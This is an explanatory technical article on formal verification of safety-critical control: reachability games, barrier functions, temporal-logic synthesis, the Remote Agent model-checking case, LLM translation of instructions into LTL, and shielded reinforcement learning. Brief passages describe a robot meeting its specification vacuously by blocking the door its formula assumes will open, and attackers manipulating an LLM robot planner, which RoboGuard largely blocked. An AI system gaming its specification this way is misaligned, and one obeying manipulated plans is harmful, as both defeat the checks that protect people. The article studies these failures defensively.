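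### Reading the evasive turn from the solution

In the sum that defines H, the evader's turning rate u is multiplied by V_x y − V_y x − V_ψ. The evader maximizes the sum by turning as hard as it can, left when this expression is positive and right when it is negative. The solution therefore includes a steering rule for every state. Where the two turns are equally good, as when the pursuer comes head-on, the value function may have a kink and no definite slope. The proof uses viscosity solutions, which allow such kinks.

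The evader does not have to follow this rule all the time. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) points out that a system that starts outside the unsafe set can take any action, as long as it applies the best evasive action whenever it reaches the boundary. A safety filter works this way, checking each proposed action and replacing unsafe ones. In Mitchell's example, the evader wants to fly east and the pursuer keeps turning towards it. The filter leaves the evader's steering unchanged until the pursuer is about to enter the unsafe set.

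Mitchell also applied the method to hybrid systems, such as a landing airliner. The states from which the airliner can land safely may differ from those from which it can abort the landing and climb away. The cockpit display may not show the pilot whether climbing away is still possible, and Mitchell's slides include a revised design.

For two identical aircraft, game theory gives exact points on the boundary of the unsafe set. Mitchell and colleagues compared their grid solution with about 240,000 such points. The largest error was about one grid cell's width, and the average was less than 3 per cent of that. The errors can go in either direction. HyTech over-approximates the unsafe set, but this program is designed to approximate it as closely as possible, so it may label a thin layer of unsafe states as safe. The theorem therefore applies to the exact solution, and the computed set is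 not, strictly speaking, sound. A user can add a margin, or use a different family of algorithms that guarantees an over-approximation but locates the boundary less precisely.

Mitchell and colleagues then tried the method on recorded air traffic over northern California and Nevada, using the aircraft's real speeds and turning limits. They defined a collision as coming within five nautical miles, the legal minimum separation. For each pair they solved two games, with each aircraft as the evader in turn. In about 1,600 cases the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. Mitchell's slides list 25 conflicts and two false alarms for what appears to be the same sample. The researchers checked each alarm by looking at whether a controller had changed an aircraft's path. In one case the computed set flagged a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco and another from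 Anchorage to Los Angeles, and the controller had told the first to descend to 24,000 feet. This is good evidence that the set works as an alarm, but it doesn't test the computed turns, because no aircraft flew them.

### The cost of the grid

The grid needs a value for every combination of the state variables, so each new variable multiplies its size. The figures in the table are for 100 points per variable and four bytes per value.

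| Variables | Example | Values to store | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two aircraft in relative coordinates | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
| 6 | The same aircraft, each with its own position and heading | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 12 | A drone's position, orientation, velocity and rates of rotation | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes |

In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could handle up to three variables interactively, and four or five slowly. Fifteen years later Bansal and Tomlin still put the limit at five. Others had handled seven on a very coarse grid, but numerical errors quickly built up.

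Computers have become much faster, but the computing time still grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solves the two-aircraft game in 8.9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, with 51 points per variable. With 101 points, it takes 102 milliseconds. A pursuit game with four variables takes 0.22 seconds at 51 points. At the same speed per grid point, a game with six variables would take about ten minutes, and one with twelve would take more than 300,000 years.

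The speed matters because a set computed in advance is valid only for the conditions assumed in the computation. If the wind strengthens or the road becomes icy, a robot can now recompute a small problem several times a second instead of relying on an outdated answer. Weekly and Bayen demonstrated this with six simulated drones fighting wildfires in shifting wind, using the calculation to determine which drone could reach a fire first. They propose using the method as a safety filter for driverless cars and for robots run by large neural networks, but leave testing this to future work.

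The computing time needed also pushes researchers towards simple equations of motion. In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) rate the models used in formal methods as less realistic than simulated tests or road tests, and explain that detailed models take too long to analyse.

### Splitting the problem or learning the solution

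One way around the limit is to split a large problem into smaller ones. Two problems with three variables each need 2 million values in total, while one problem with six variables needs a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the method, describes a technique that does this without losing accuracy for some systems whose parts share variables. Its inventors used it on six- and ten-variable models of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. When the parts depend on each other more closely, the analyst can treat a variable from one part as a disturbance in another and assume the worst about it, which makes the answer cautious but still safe.

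Splitting the problem carelessly can lose the guarantee. Bansal and Tomlin show that with three vehicles, solving the game for each pair and combining the three unsafe sets misses some unsafe states. An evader's best escape from the pursuer may lead it into the other evader, and solving for one pair at a time leaves this out. In their simulation, the pursuer starts outside all the pairwise unsafe sets and still forces the two evaders to collide.

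Another approach, FaSTrack, separates planning from control. A planner computes a route using simple equations, and a reachability calculation done beforehand bounds how far the real vehicle can stray from any such route. The planner then keeps at least that distance from obstacles. Bansal and colleagues report that a simulated quadrotor, modelled with ten variables, used this method to follow a planned path in three dimensions.

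Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs a value. Training does not need correct answers. The program picks random states, measures how badly the network's output violates the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. Training begins at the end of the period, where the value is ℓ, and gradually moves back in time. The equation contains the slopes of the value, so the network has to get these right too, and Bansal and Tomlin built it from sine functions for this reason. Networks made from more common functions had errors about ten times as large.

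Training took about 16 hours for the two-aircraft game with three variables and 17 hours for the same game with six, so the three additional variables added only about an hour. The full three-vehicle game, with nine variables, took 20 hours. A problem with ten variables, in which two cars have to pass a broken-down vehicle on a narrow road, took 25 hours.

In return, DeepReach gives up the guarantee. In the two-aircraft game, where a grid solution was available for comparison, the unsafe set was wrong by 0.43 per cent of its volume. That error is small, but it can include unsafe states labelled safe, and with nine or ten variables there is no grid solution to show where they are. Hofgard proved in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* that the learned solution approaches the true one if the training error goes to zero, but real training stops before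 that. Later methods estimate the remaining error from samples and enlarge the unsafe set to match, which gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

Reachability filters have also worked on real hardware. Bansal and colleagues describe a quadrotor that learned to fly by trial and error while a filter overrode dangerous commands. The drone did not crash, although the safety calculation treated it as a single moving point. When the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance, the drone moved safely away from it. The filter also compared the drone's motion with its model and intervened earlier when the two disagreed, much as the ground robot's model monitor does.

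### Barrier certificates

A grid answers the question for every state. Often a designer needs less, namely a proof that one system never gets from its starting states to the unsafe ones. For this it is enough to find a boundary between the two sets that the system cannot cross. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, describe such a boundary by a function B of the state, with three conditions:

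- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B never increases as the system moves, whatever the disturbances do.

B starts at or below zero and cannot rise, so the system never reaches a state in which B is positive. This is a proof by invariant, like the second thermostat proof, with B ≤ 0 as the invariant. A hybrid system has a separate function for each mode, and an extra condition ensures that switching modes cannot make the value positive.

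Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a weaker third condition, which applies only where B is zero. It accepts more functions, but as printed it can hold even when B goes from negative to positive. For example, suppose a point moves along a line at speed 1, so that x′ = 1, and let B = x³. The rate of change of B is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, so the weaker condition holds. Yet the point moves from x = −1, where B is negative, to x = 1, where B is positive. Requiring B to decrease strictly wherever it is zero repairs the condition.

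To find B, Prajna and Jadbabaie assume that it is a polynomial and have a computer search for coefficients that meet the three conditions. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is always positive. If the equations of motion are also polynomials, standard optimisation software can search for coefficients that allow all the conditions to be written using sums of squares.

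This search grows far more slowly with the number of variables than a grid does. A polynomial of degree four has 35 coefficients in three variables, 210 in six and 1,820 in twelve. But an unsuccessful search proves nothing, because the system may be unsafe, or it may need a polynomial of higher degree or a function that is not a polynomial. Prajna and Jadbabaie say that constructing these certificates is generally not easy.

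### A filter for cruise control

Barrier certificates are a way to check an existing controller. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) use the same idea to correct a controller while it runs. One of their examples is adaptive cruise control, which holds the driver's set speed but has to keep a safe distance from the car in front.

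Their function h has the opposite sign from B, so a state is safe when h is zero or more. A common rule asks for a gap in metres of half the speed in kilometres per hour, which is the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds. If D is the gap in metres and v the car's speed in metres per second, this gives

h = D − 1.8v.

Older methods required that h never decrease. That is safe but much too strict, because a car 200 m behind another could never close the gap. Ames and colleagues let h decrease, but more slowly the closer it is to zero. In its simplest form their condition is

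ḣ ≥ −γh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. If h shrinks as fast as the condition permits, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−γt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. A car that starts with a positive h therefore keeps it positive.

The gap changes at the difference between the two speeds, so ḣ equals the lead car's speed, minus v, minus 1.8 times the car's acceleration a. Suppose the car is driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 50 m behind a car doing 20 m/s, and γ is 0.5 per second. Then h = 50 − 45 = 5 m, and the condition becomes

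20 − 25 − 1.8a ≥ −0.5 × 5,

which gives a ≤ −1.39 m/s². The car has to brake at about 1.4 m/s² or harder, although it is still 5 m further back than the rule requires.

The filter applies this limit by solving a small optimisation problem in every control cycle. It chooses the acceleration a that minimises (a − a₀)² subject to ḣ ≥ −γh, where a₀ is the acceleration the cruise control commands. If the cruise control commands braking at 2 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. If the cruise control commands speeding up at 1 m/s², the filter replaces this with braking at 1.39 m/s². The next table shows the result if the cruise control keeps commanding the car to speed up while the lead car stays at 20 m/s.

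| Time | Speed | Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25.0 m/s | 50.0 m | 5.0 m | −1.39 m/s² |
| 2 s | 22.6 m/s | 42.5 m | 1.8 m | −0.94 m/s² |
| 5 s | 20.8 m/s | 37.9 m | 0.4 m | −0.34 m/s² |
| 10 s | 20.1 m/s | 36.2 m | 0.03 m | −0.04 m/s² |

The car settles smoothly behind the other at a gap of 36 m, exactly 1.8 seconds at 20 m/s.

When there is only one acceleration to choose, the controller only has to compare two numbers. For a machine with several motors and several safety conditions, it has to solve a quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints. Computers can do this fast enough for a control loop. Ames and colleagues also included the driver's set speed in the program, with a penalty for missing it, but the safety condition must always hold. They tested the method on simulated cruise control and lane keeping. *Safety-Critical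 Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023) applies the same kind of filter to a controller that smooths mixed traffic but does not guarantee safety by itself.

### Limited brakes and wrong measurements

The function h = D − 1.8v does not include the car's braking limit. Suppose that limit is 4 m/s² and the car is driving at 25 m/s with a gap of 45 m, so h is zero. If the lead car is travelling at 20 m/s, the filter requires braking at 2.8 m/s², which is within the limit. If the lead car is travelling at 10 m/s, the filter requires 8.3 m/s². No permitted acceleration then satisfies the condition, so the optimisation problem has no solution and the theorem no longer applies.

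As with the water tank, the condition has to be stronger. When the lead car is slower by more than 1.8 × 4 = 7.2 m/s, the gap must include extra room for the time the brakes need. This extra distance is (c − 7.2)²/8, where c is the difference in speed. For a lead car at 10 m/s it is 7.6 m, which raises the required gap from 45 to 52.6 m. For a stationary car it is almost 40 m. The formula still assumes that the lead car keeps a constant speed, so it needs a further correction if the lead car brakes. Ames and colleagues account for both changes in the lead car's speed and a limited braking force.

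No general method produces such functions, and Bansal and Tomlin name limits on control and disturbances as the main difficulty. Reachability analysis handles these limits automatically because it considers only actions the machine can perform. Cruise control has three variables, the gap and the two speeds, so the function could be computed on a grid. For a robot with twelve variables, the designer has to find a function by insight, restrict the search to polynomials, or train a neural network without certainty that the result is correct.

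Even with a good function, the filter depends on accurate measurements and equations. If the distance sensor reads 3 m too high, the car in the table settles at 33 m instead of 36 m. Subtracting the largest possible sensor error from the reading corrects this, as it did for the ground robot.

An error in speed or braking acts on ḣ instead, and its effect depends on γ. If the true ḣ is below the calculated one by up to δ, then h can fall as low as −δ/γ. On a downhill road where the car brakes 0.3 m/s² less than the filter commands, δ is 0.54 m/s and the car ends up 1.1 m too close. If the radar overstates the lead car's speed by 2 m/s, the shortfall is 4 m. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) deals with such disturbances. Raising γ from 0.5 to 2 would reduce the 4 m to 1 m. But in the case in the first row of the table, the filter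 would then let the car accelerate at up to 2.8 m/s² towards the slower car, and the car would have to brake later and harder.

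## Robots given tasks in temporal logic

The aircraft game and the cruise-control filter each enforce one rule, that the machine never enters certain states. A robot with a task needs a longer specification, because it also has to visit places and react to what it finds there. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) showed how a computer can turn such a specification into a controller. The method, reactive synthesis, either produces a controller that meets the specification or reports that none exists.

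### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how the truth of statements, called propositions, changes from step to step. Typical propositions are "the robot is in region 5" and "the camera is on". LTL adds four main operators to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if".

| Operator | Written | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Next | ○p | p is true at the next step. |
| Always | □p | p is true now and at every later step. |
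| Eventually | ◇p | p is true now or at some later step. |
| Until | p U q | q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that. |

Operators can be combined. For example, □◇p means that however long the robot has been running, p will be true again, which is how a user specifies a patrol. LTL can express the order of events but not how long they take, so a 60-second deadline needs an extra proposition, which a clock sets to true.

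In the main example of Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot moves through a workspace with 12 regions and looks for a target called Nemo in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. If it finds Nemo, it has to stay there and turn on its camera. If Nemo disappears, it has to turn the camera off and resume the search.

### From a map to a controller

The user first divides the map into convex polygons and gives each a proposition, so that r5 is true when the robot is in region 5. The proposition "camera" is true when the camera is on, and "nemo" is true when the robot's sensor detects Nemo. The specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the robot's behavior.

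| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | ¬nemo | At the start, the robot does not detect Nemo. |
| Assumption | □((¬r1 ∧ ¬r3 ∧ ¬r5 ∧ ¬r8) → (○nemo ↔ nemo)) | Outside the four search regions, the sensor reading does not change. |
| Guarantee | □(r1 → (○r1 ∨ ○r9)), and a similar formula for each region | From region 1, the robot can stay or move to region 9, which borders it. |
| Guarantee | □(○nemo → (same region ∧ ○camera)) | If the robot detects Nemo, it stays where it is with the camera on. |
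| Guarantee | □(¬○nemo → ¬○camera) | Otherwise the camera is off. |
| Guarantee | □◇(r1 ∨ nemo), and the same for r3, r5 and r8 | The robot keeps returning to each search region unless it detects Nemo. |

Two further guarantees are that the robot starts in region 1, 2 or 3 with its camera off, and that it is in exactly one region at a time. The complete formula is "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold", and it contains no route.

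A synthesis algorithm by Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar then treats the task as a game between the robot and its environment. In each round the environment sets the sensor reading, within the assumptions, and the robot responds by choosing its next region and actions. As in the aircraft game, the strategy has to work in the worst case, so the robot wins if it can meet its guarantees whatever readings the environment chooses. Here, though, the robot chooses last, because it senses before it acts.

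The 14 propositions have 16,384 combinations of true and false, but the rules allow at most 16: one for each of the 12 regions with Nemo absent, and one for each of the four search regions with Nemo present. The algorithm can find a way to region 1 by working backwards. Region 9 borders region 1, region 12 borders region 9, and region 2 borders region 12. Nemo cannot appear in regions 2, 12 or 9, so a robot in region 2 can certainly reach region 1 in three moves. Repeating this for every goal gives an automaton, a diagram that shows the robot's next move for each permitted reading.

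The last step turns moves between regions into motion. For each move, a small controller steers the robot from any point in its current region into the next one without entering a third. The controller maps the polygonal region onto a disc, calculates a smooth slope there and maps it back to the region as a slope, which the robot follows downhill. The automaton selects the controller. Because the robot reads its sensors all the time, it can change its destination partway through a region.

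Kress-Gazit and colleagues use a robot that can move immediately in any direction. A car-like robot needs different small controllers, but the automaton stays the same as long as those controllers guarantee the same moves between regions.

### A guarantee that depends on its assumptions

The theorem is that the robot meets its guarantees in every run, from every permitted starting state, provided the environment satisfies the assumptions, the map is correct and the sensors are perfect. If the environment violates an assumption, the complete formula is true whatever the robot does, so the proof no longer establishes anything about the robot's behaviour.

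Some false assumptions are easy to notice because execution stops with an error. This happens if the robot detects Nemo in region 9, since the automaton has no transition for that reading, and it probably also happens if somebody picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere. A missed detection is harder to notice. If the sensor misses Nemo in region 5, the robot drives on and every formula in the table remains true, because "nemo" refers to the sensor reading rather than to whether Nemo is actually there.

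Because of the "if" in the formula, a robot can also satisfy it without doing its job. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention that a robot can do this by preventing the environment from reaching its assumed goals. Suppose a user assumes that a door opens again and again, but the robot can block it. If the robot keeps the door shut, the assumption is false and the formula is satisfied, whether or not the robot does its job.

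Sometimes one robot's behavior guarantees an assumption that another robot's controller makes about its environment. In a version with two robots, the first looks for Nemo and sends a message with its region, and the second joins it and turns on a light. The second robot's controller assumes that it never receives messages about two regions at once. The first robot guarantees this by reporting only the region it is in.

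If no controller can meet the specification, the algorithm reports this. The cause may be a contradiction, such as "go to region 1 and never leave region 4", a missing connection on the map, or an environment that can always block the robot. In a larger example with 35 regions, a robot had to herd dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points under ten rules. One rule forbade herding a dog and a cat together. Another required the robot to start herding any dog it saw unless it was already herding a cat, and a third required it to start herding any cat it saw unless it was already herding a mouse. If a dog and a cat appeared together, the robot could not obey all three. The algorithm could not produce a controller until the researchers added an exception for cats seen together with dogs.

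### The cost of more propositions

For LTL in general, synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore restrict formulas to the pattern in the table, for which the time grows at most with the cube of the number of states. This excludes some requirements, such as ◇□p, which means that p eventually becomes true and stays true forever.

The number of states can still double with every added proposition. In 2009 an automaton with a few hundred states took a few seconds on a desktop computer, and one with 50,000 states took about an hour. If the time grows with the cube of the number of states, adding a yes-or-no sensor that doubles the states would increase that hour to eight. Careful coding can reduce the number of propositions. The herding example numbers its regions in binary, which takes 6 propositions instead of 35.

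Later work relaxed the assumption of a complete map. In *Iterative Temporal Motion Planning for Hybrid Systems in Partially Unknown Environments* (Maly, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2013), a robot replans when it discovers an obstacle, without repeating the part of the computation that depends on the formula. In *Revising Motion Planning under Linear Temporal Logic Specifications in Partially Known Workspaces* (Guo, Johansson and Dimarogonas), the robot also updates its map as it moves, checks its current plan against the new map, and revises the plan if necessary.

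### Checking software that already exists: the Remote Agent

Synthesis builds a new controller, whereas model checking searches every run of a finite model of an existing controller for one that violates the specification. If the model checker finds such a run, it prints the sequence of steps, which helps a programmer locate the error.

NASA tried formal verification on the Remote Agent, software that planned and carried out the activities of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 without step-by-step commands from Earth. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) describes how they used the model checker SPIN to analyse the component that executes plans. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, compares this 1997 analysis with a second one made after a failure in space.

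The component runs many tasks at once. To keep one task from turning a camera off while another needs it on, each task locks the properties it depends on. A monitoring task called the daemon wakes up when something changes and checks that the locked properties still hold. The team checked two requirements:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- □(property broken → ◇ tasks informed): whenever a locked property fails, every task that depends on it eventually finds out.

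The team found five errors with SPIN. One violated the rule about locks, three violated the rule about broken properties, and one made the program do some work twice. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found them. Each search took at most 20 seconds and covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states. Most of the effort went into building the model, which took 12 person-weeks because the team had to condense about 3,000 lines of Lisp code into 500 lines that SPIN could read.

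One of the errors depended on unlucky timing:

1. The daemon finds everything in order and sees that no new event has arrived, so it decides to go to sleep.
2. Before it falls asleep, a property fails and another task sends the wake-up signal. The daemon is not yet waiting for a signal, so this has no effect.
3. The daemon goes to sleep and misses the failure.

The team proposed putting the check for new events and the start of the wait in one protected block, so that no other task can run between them.

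The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. Less than a day later, after it had achieved 70 per cent of its objectives, its plan-executing component stopped responding. Two of the component's tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same gap between checking for events and going to sleep, in code that programmers had written after the 1997 analysis ended. More than 300 hours of testing on the ground system had not triggered the deadlock.

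The spacecraft team found the cause the same day and completed the remaining objectives on Friday. Over the following weekend, a NASA group that knew little except that two processes had failed to communicate tried to find the error independently. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, partly because they resembled the error from 1997. Others wrote a small model of those lines in Java, and a tool that translates Java for SPIN found the deadlock.

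The case is strong evidence that exhaustive search finds timing errors that testing misses. Finding no errors in 1997 would have proved much less than finding them did, because the team simplified the Lisp program by hand and did not prove that the model kept all the program's faults. Synthesis would not have entirely removed the risk of a mismatch between model and program, because the robot's game treats sensing and acting as one uninterrupted round, and the software that runs the resulting controller has to ensure that nothing interrupts it.

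### Language models that write the formula

Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that writing LTL takes experience and is not always intuitive. Many recent systems use a large language model to write it.

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a user types an instruction in English. A language model translates it into LTL, and a fixed set of rules translates the formula back into stilted but exact English. If the user confirms this version, a synthesis program produces the controller.

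To test how well language models translate English into temporal logic, Bayat and colleagues randomly generated 897 different formulas and described each in several ways. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, produced a formula with the right meaning 69 per cent of the time when it saw a few examples first. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Some of the errors came from unclear English. The researchers had already rewritten 29 per cent of the paraphrases after finding sentences that no model translated correctly, and this rewriting raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

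The same model correctly translated only 48 per cent of instructions for a wheeled robot among coloured regions. The synthesis program was much more reliable, finding a controller for 97 per cent of the correctly translated instructions it supported. All of those controllers met their specification.

Newer models do better. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) compared two of them with their own small translator, which runs on the robot.

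| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Onboard translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting places, carrying objects, taking photos | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Complex formulas about coloured regions, from the data of Bayat and colleagues | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The onboard translator chooses from fixed answers to questions such as "must the robot avoid a place?", so every formula it produces is grammatical. A grammatical formula can still have the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) gave a small model, Mistral-7B, a set of aids that included grammar rules and examples. These raised the share of valid formulas from 10 to 92.8 per cent, but only 38.5 per cent had the intended meaning.

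### A correct check of the wrong formula

The correct formula for the instruction "if you see a person, stop" is □(person → ○stopped). If a translator writes ◇ instead of □, the formula is still grammatical but requires almost nothing of the robot. An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a single moment with nobody in view permanently satisfies ◇(person → ○stopped). The robot could then drive into every person it sees, and a model checker would correctly report no violation. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call this problem false assurance in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies.

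A formula that is too strict is usually easy to notice, because the checker rejects good plans or the synthesis program finds no controller, but one that is too weak lets bad plans through without warning.

This can happen even with several safeguards, as in the farm robot system in *As You Wish* (2026), by Zuzuárregui and Carpin. One language model writes the robot's plan, and another, working separately, writes an LTL formula from the same instruction. A third model, from a different company, judges whether sample runs that satisfy the formula match the instruction. SPIN then checks the plan against the formula, and errors go back to the models for another attempt.

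Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried 14 missions five times each and counted 63 of the 70 attempts as successes, including all 20 attempts at missions from farmers. But one of the farmers' missions was to plant a 300-foot row of beans, and the field measured only about 285 by 275 feet. The plan would have taken the robot out of the field, yet it passed every check, even though the models had the field's dimensions. The checks covered the sequence of actions, not whether they fitted into the available space. The system uses a form of linear temporal logic without "always", so it cannot directly express "always stay in the field", although it could express "stay in the field until the mission is finished".

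Asking the user to confirm the formula in plain English may catch such mistakes, but Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how often it does. Another approach gives the language model less to translate. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a language model proposes plans for a problem already stated in formal terms, and programs check each plan and its waypoints before a wheeled Jackal robot carries it out.

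*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes RoboGuard, which concentrates on safety rules. A trusted language model turns the rules into temporal-logic formulas, and a synthesis program changes any plan that would break them. When attackers manipulated the planning model, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92 per cent to below 3 per cent. It protects people only from dangers that somebody has written a rule for, and only if the robot recognises when the rule applies.

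## Learning agents restricted by a proved safety filter

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually forms a policy, a rule for choosing the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent may take millions of unsafe actions while it learns, and that it ends up with a safe policy only if the reward reflects every safety concern. Unsafe actions do no damage in a simulator, but a mistake such as falling down stairs can damage a real robot.

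A safety filter can help because it works regardless of what proposes the actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built such a filter, which they call a shield, from a temporal-logic specification. They compute the shield by solving a game, much as Kress-Gazit and colleagues did for the robot that looks for Nemo. The synthesis program of Kress-Gazit and colleagues returns one winning strategy, whereas a shield allows every move after which the game can still be won, and the agent chooses among them.

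### A robot and a pit

A shield needs a safety specification and an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states of what the environment can do. Suppose a robot moves along a row of numbered cells towards a pit at cell 0. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2. In each step it first changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves as many cells as its new speed. The specification is that it never reaches the pit.

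The winning region is the set of states from which the robot can avoid the pit forever. To find it, a program starts with every state outside the pit and removes any state in which all the robot's actions lead out of the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.

- At speed 0, the robot can stay where it is, so every cell from 1 upwards is in the winning region.
- At speed 1, it can slow to 0 before it moves, so again every cell from 1 upwards is in the region.
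- At speed 2, it can slow only to 1, so it has to move at least one cell. From cell 1 this takes it into the pit, and the program removes that state. From cell 2 it can reach cell 1 at speed 1, which is in the region.

A second round removes nothing. The winning region therefore contains every state outside the pit except cell 1 at speed 2.

The shield permits an action if it leads to a state in the winning region. If the robot accelerates from speed 1, it moves two cells and arrives at speed 2, so it must land on cell 2 or beyond to stay in the winning region. It may therefore accelerate only at cell 4 or beyond. Accelerating at cell 3 would take it to cell 1, which is still outside the pit, but its next move would take it into the pit.

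| Speed now | Slow down | Keep speed | Speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not possible | from cell 1 | from cell 2 |
| 1 | from cell 1 | from cell 2 | from cell 4 |
| 2 | from cell 2 | from cell 4 | not possible |

So far, nothing has disturbed the robot's moves. Now suppose the floor is slippery in places, so the robot may slide one cell further whenever it moves. The program has to allow for the worst case on every move. At speed 2 the robot is then safe only from cell 3, and at speed 1 it may accelerate only from cell 6.

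Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield prevents every violation as long as the environment stays within the abstraction. They also proved that it forbids an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could turn that action into a violation. If the real environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the robot counts as having won the game, and the shield then permits every action. The Nemo formula has the same loophole, because it is true whenever its assumptions are false.

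Their worked example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second can flow out at any time. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres.

### Effects on reward and learning speed

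A shield can be placed before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. In the second arrangement the agent needs no information about the shield, so the shield also works with a policy that has finished learning. The agent may submit several ranked actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields on simulated tasks and compared most of them with unshielded learning.

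| Task | What the shield enforces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | It hits no walls and never stays on a bomb for more than two steps. | Only unshielded agents had negative rewards, and the shielded agent learned faster. |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | It hits neither the walls nor a moving opponent. | Only a shielded agent that ranked three actions, with no penalty for rejected ones, found the best route. |
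| Car driving around a block | It hits no walls. | The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. The unshielded one was still crashing at the end. |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | It surfaces before the oxygen runs out, and does not surface early without divers on board. | The agent never broke the rules, and its score was about the same as without a shield. |
| Hot-water tank | It never overflows or runs dry, and the valve keeps each setting for three seconds. | All agents found the best policy, the shielded ones much sooner. |

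The agent learns faster on the grids because each time the shield rejects a choice, the agent learns about both the rejected action and its replacement. An agent that ranks three actions can learn about up to four in one step.

The shields for the grids, the car and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute, because an abstraction can leave out almost everything about a task. The car's abstraction records only which side of the car is less than 60 pixels from a wall. But each shield receives its information from the simulator. In Seaquest, the agent receives only the screen image, while the shield reads the depth and oxygen level from the game's internal state.

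### Justified speculative control

Cells and steps describe a car only crudely, because its position and speed change continuously. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer instead restricted the agent with monitors derived from a KeYmaera X proof about a hybrid program, a method they call justified speculative control.

While the model monitor finds no mismatch, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. After a mismatch, it may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer reason that once the model has failed, the proof no longer shows that the permitted actions are safe, so the restriction is no longer justified. That is logically correct, but an agent early in its training has learned little about what to do instead. For a ground robot, braking would usually be a wiser fallback.

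They proved that if the environment behaves as the model allows, the agent never enters an unsafe state, even while learning. The proof holds for any learning algorithm because it uses only the restriction on the actions.

They tested the method on a simple cruise control that can speed up, brake or hold its speed relative to the car in front. The agent used Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each state. After training, they ran the policy from 12,848 starting states. In a second experiment, the simulator departed from the model by shifting the distance between the cars by two units with a probability of 5 per cent. The table shows the outcomes after 100,000 training steps.

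| Agent and simulator | Crashes | Falls too far behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, model correct | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Unrestricted, model correct | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Restricted, model sometimes wrong | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Unrestricted, model sometimes wrong | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

When the model was correct, the restricted agent avoided every crash, as the theorem guarantees, but it fell behind and lost the car in front from 96 per cent of the starting states. The article says it fell behind less often than the unrestricted agent, but the article's figures show it did so more often. The restricted agent did follow steadily from more than six times as many states. However, the unrestricted agent was a weak baseline, since it barely improved between 1,000 and 100,000 steps.

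Fulton and Platzer also tried changing the agent's reward for periods when the model fails. The reward then depends on how far the observed movement is from the model's prediction, so the agent tries to return to conditions that the model describes. Crashes fell from 41 to 34 when the simulator departed from the model half the time, and from 3 to 2 when it did so 5 per cent of the time. Differences of this size may be due to chance, since there is only one count for each setting.

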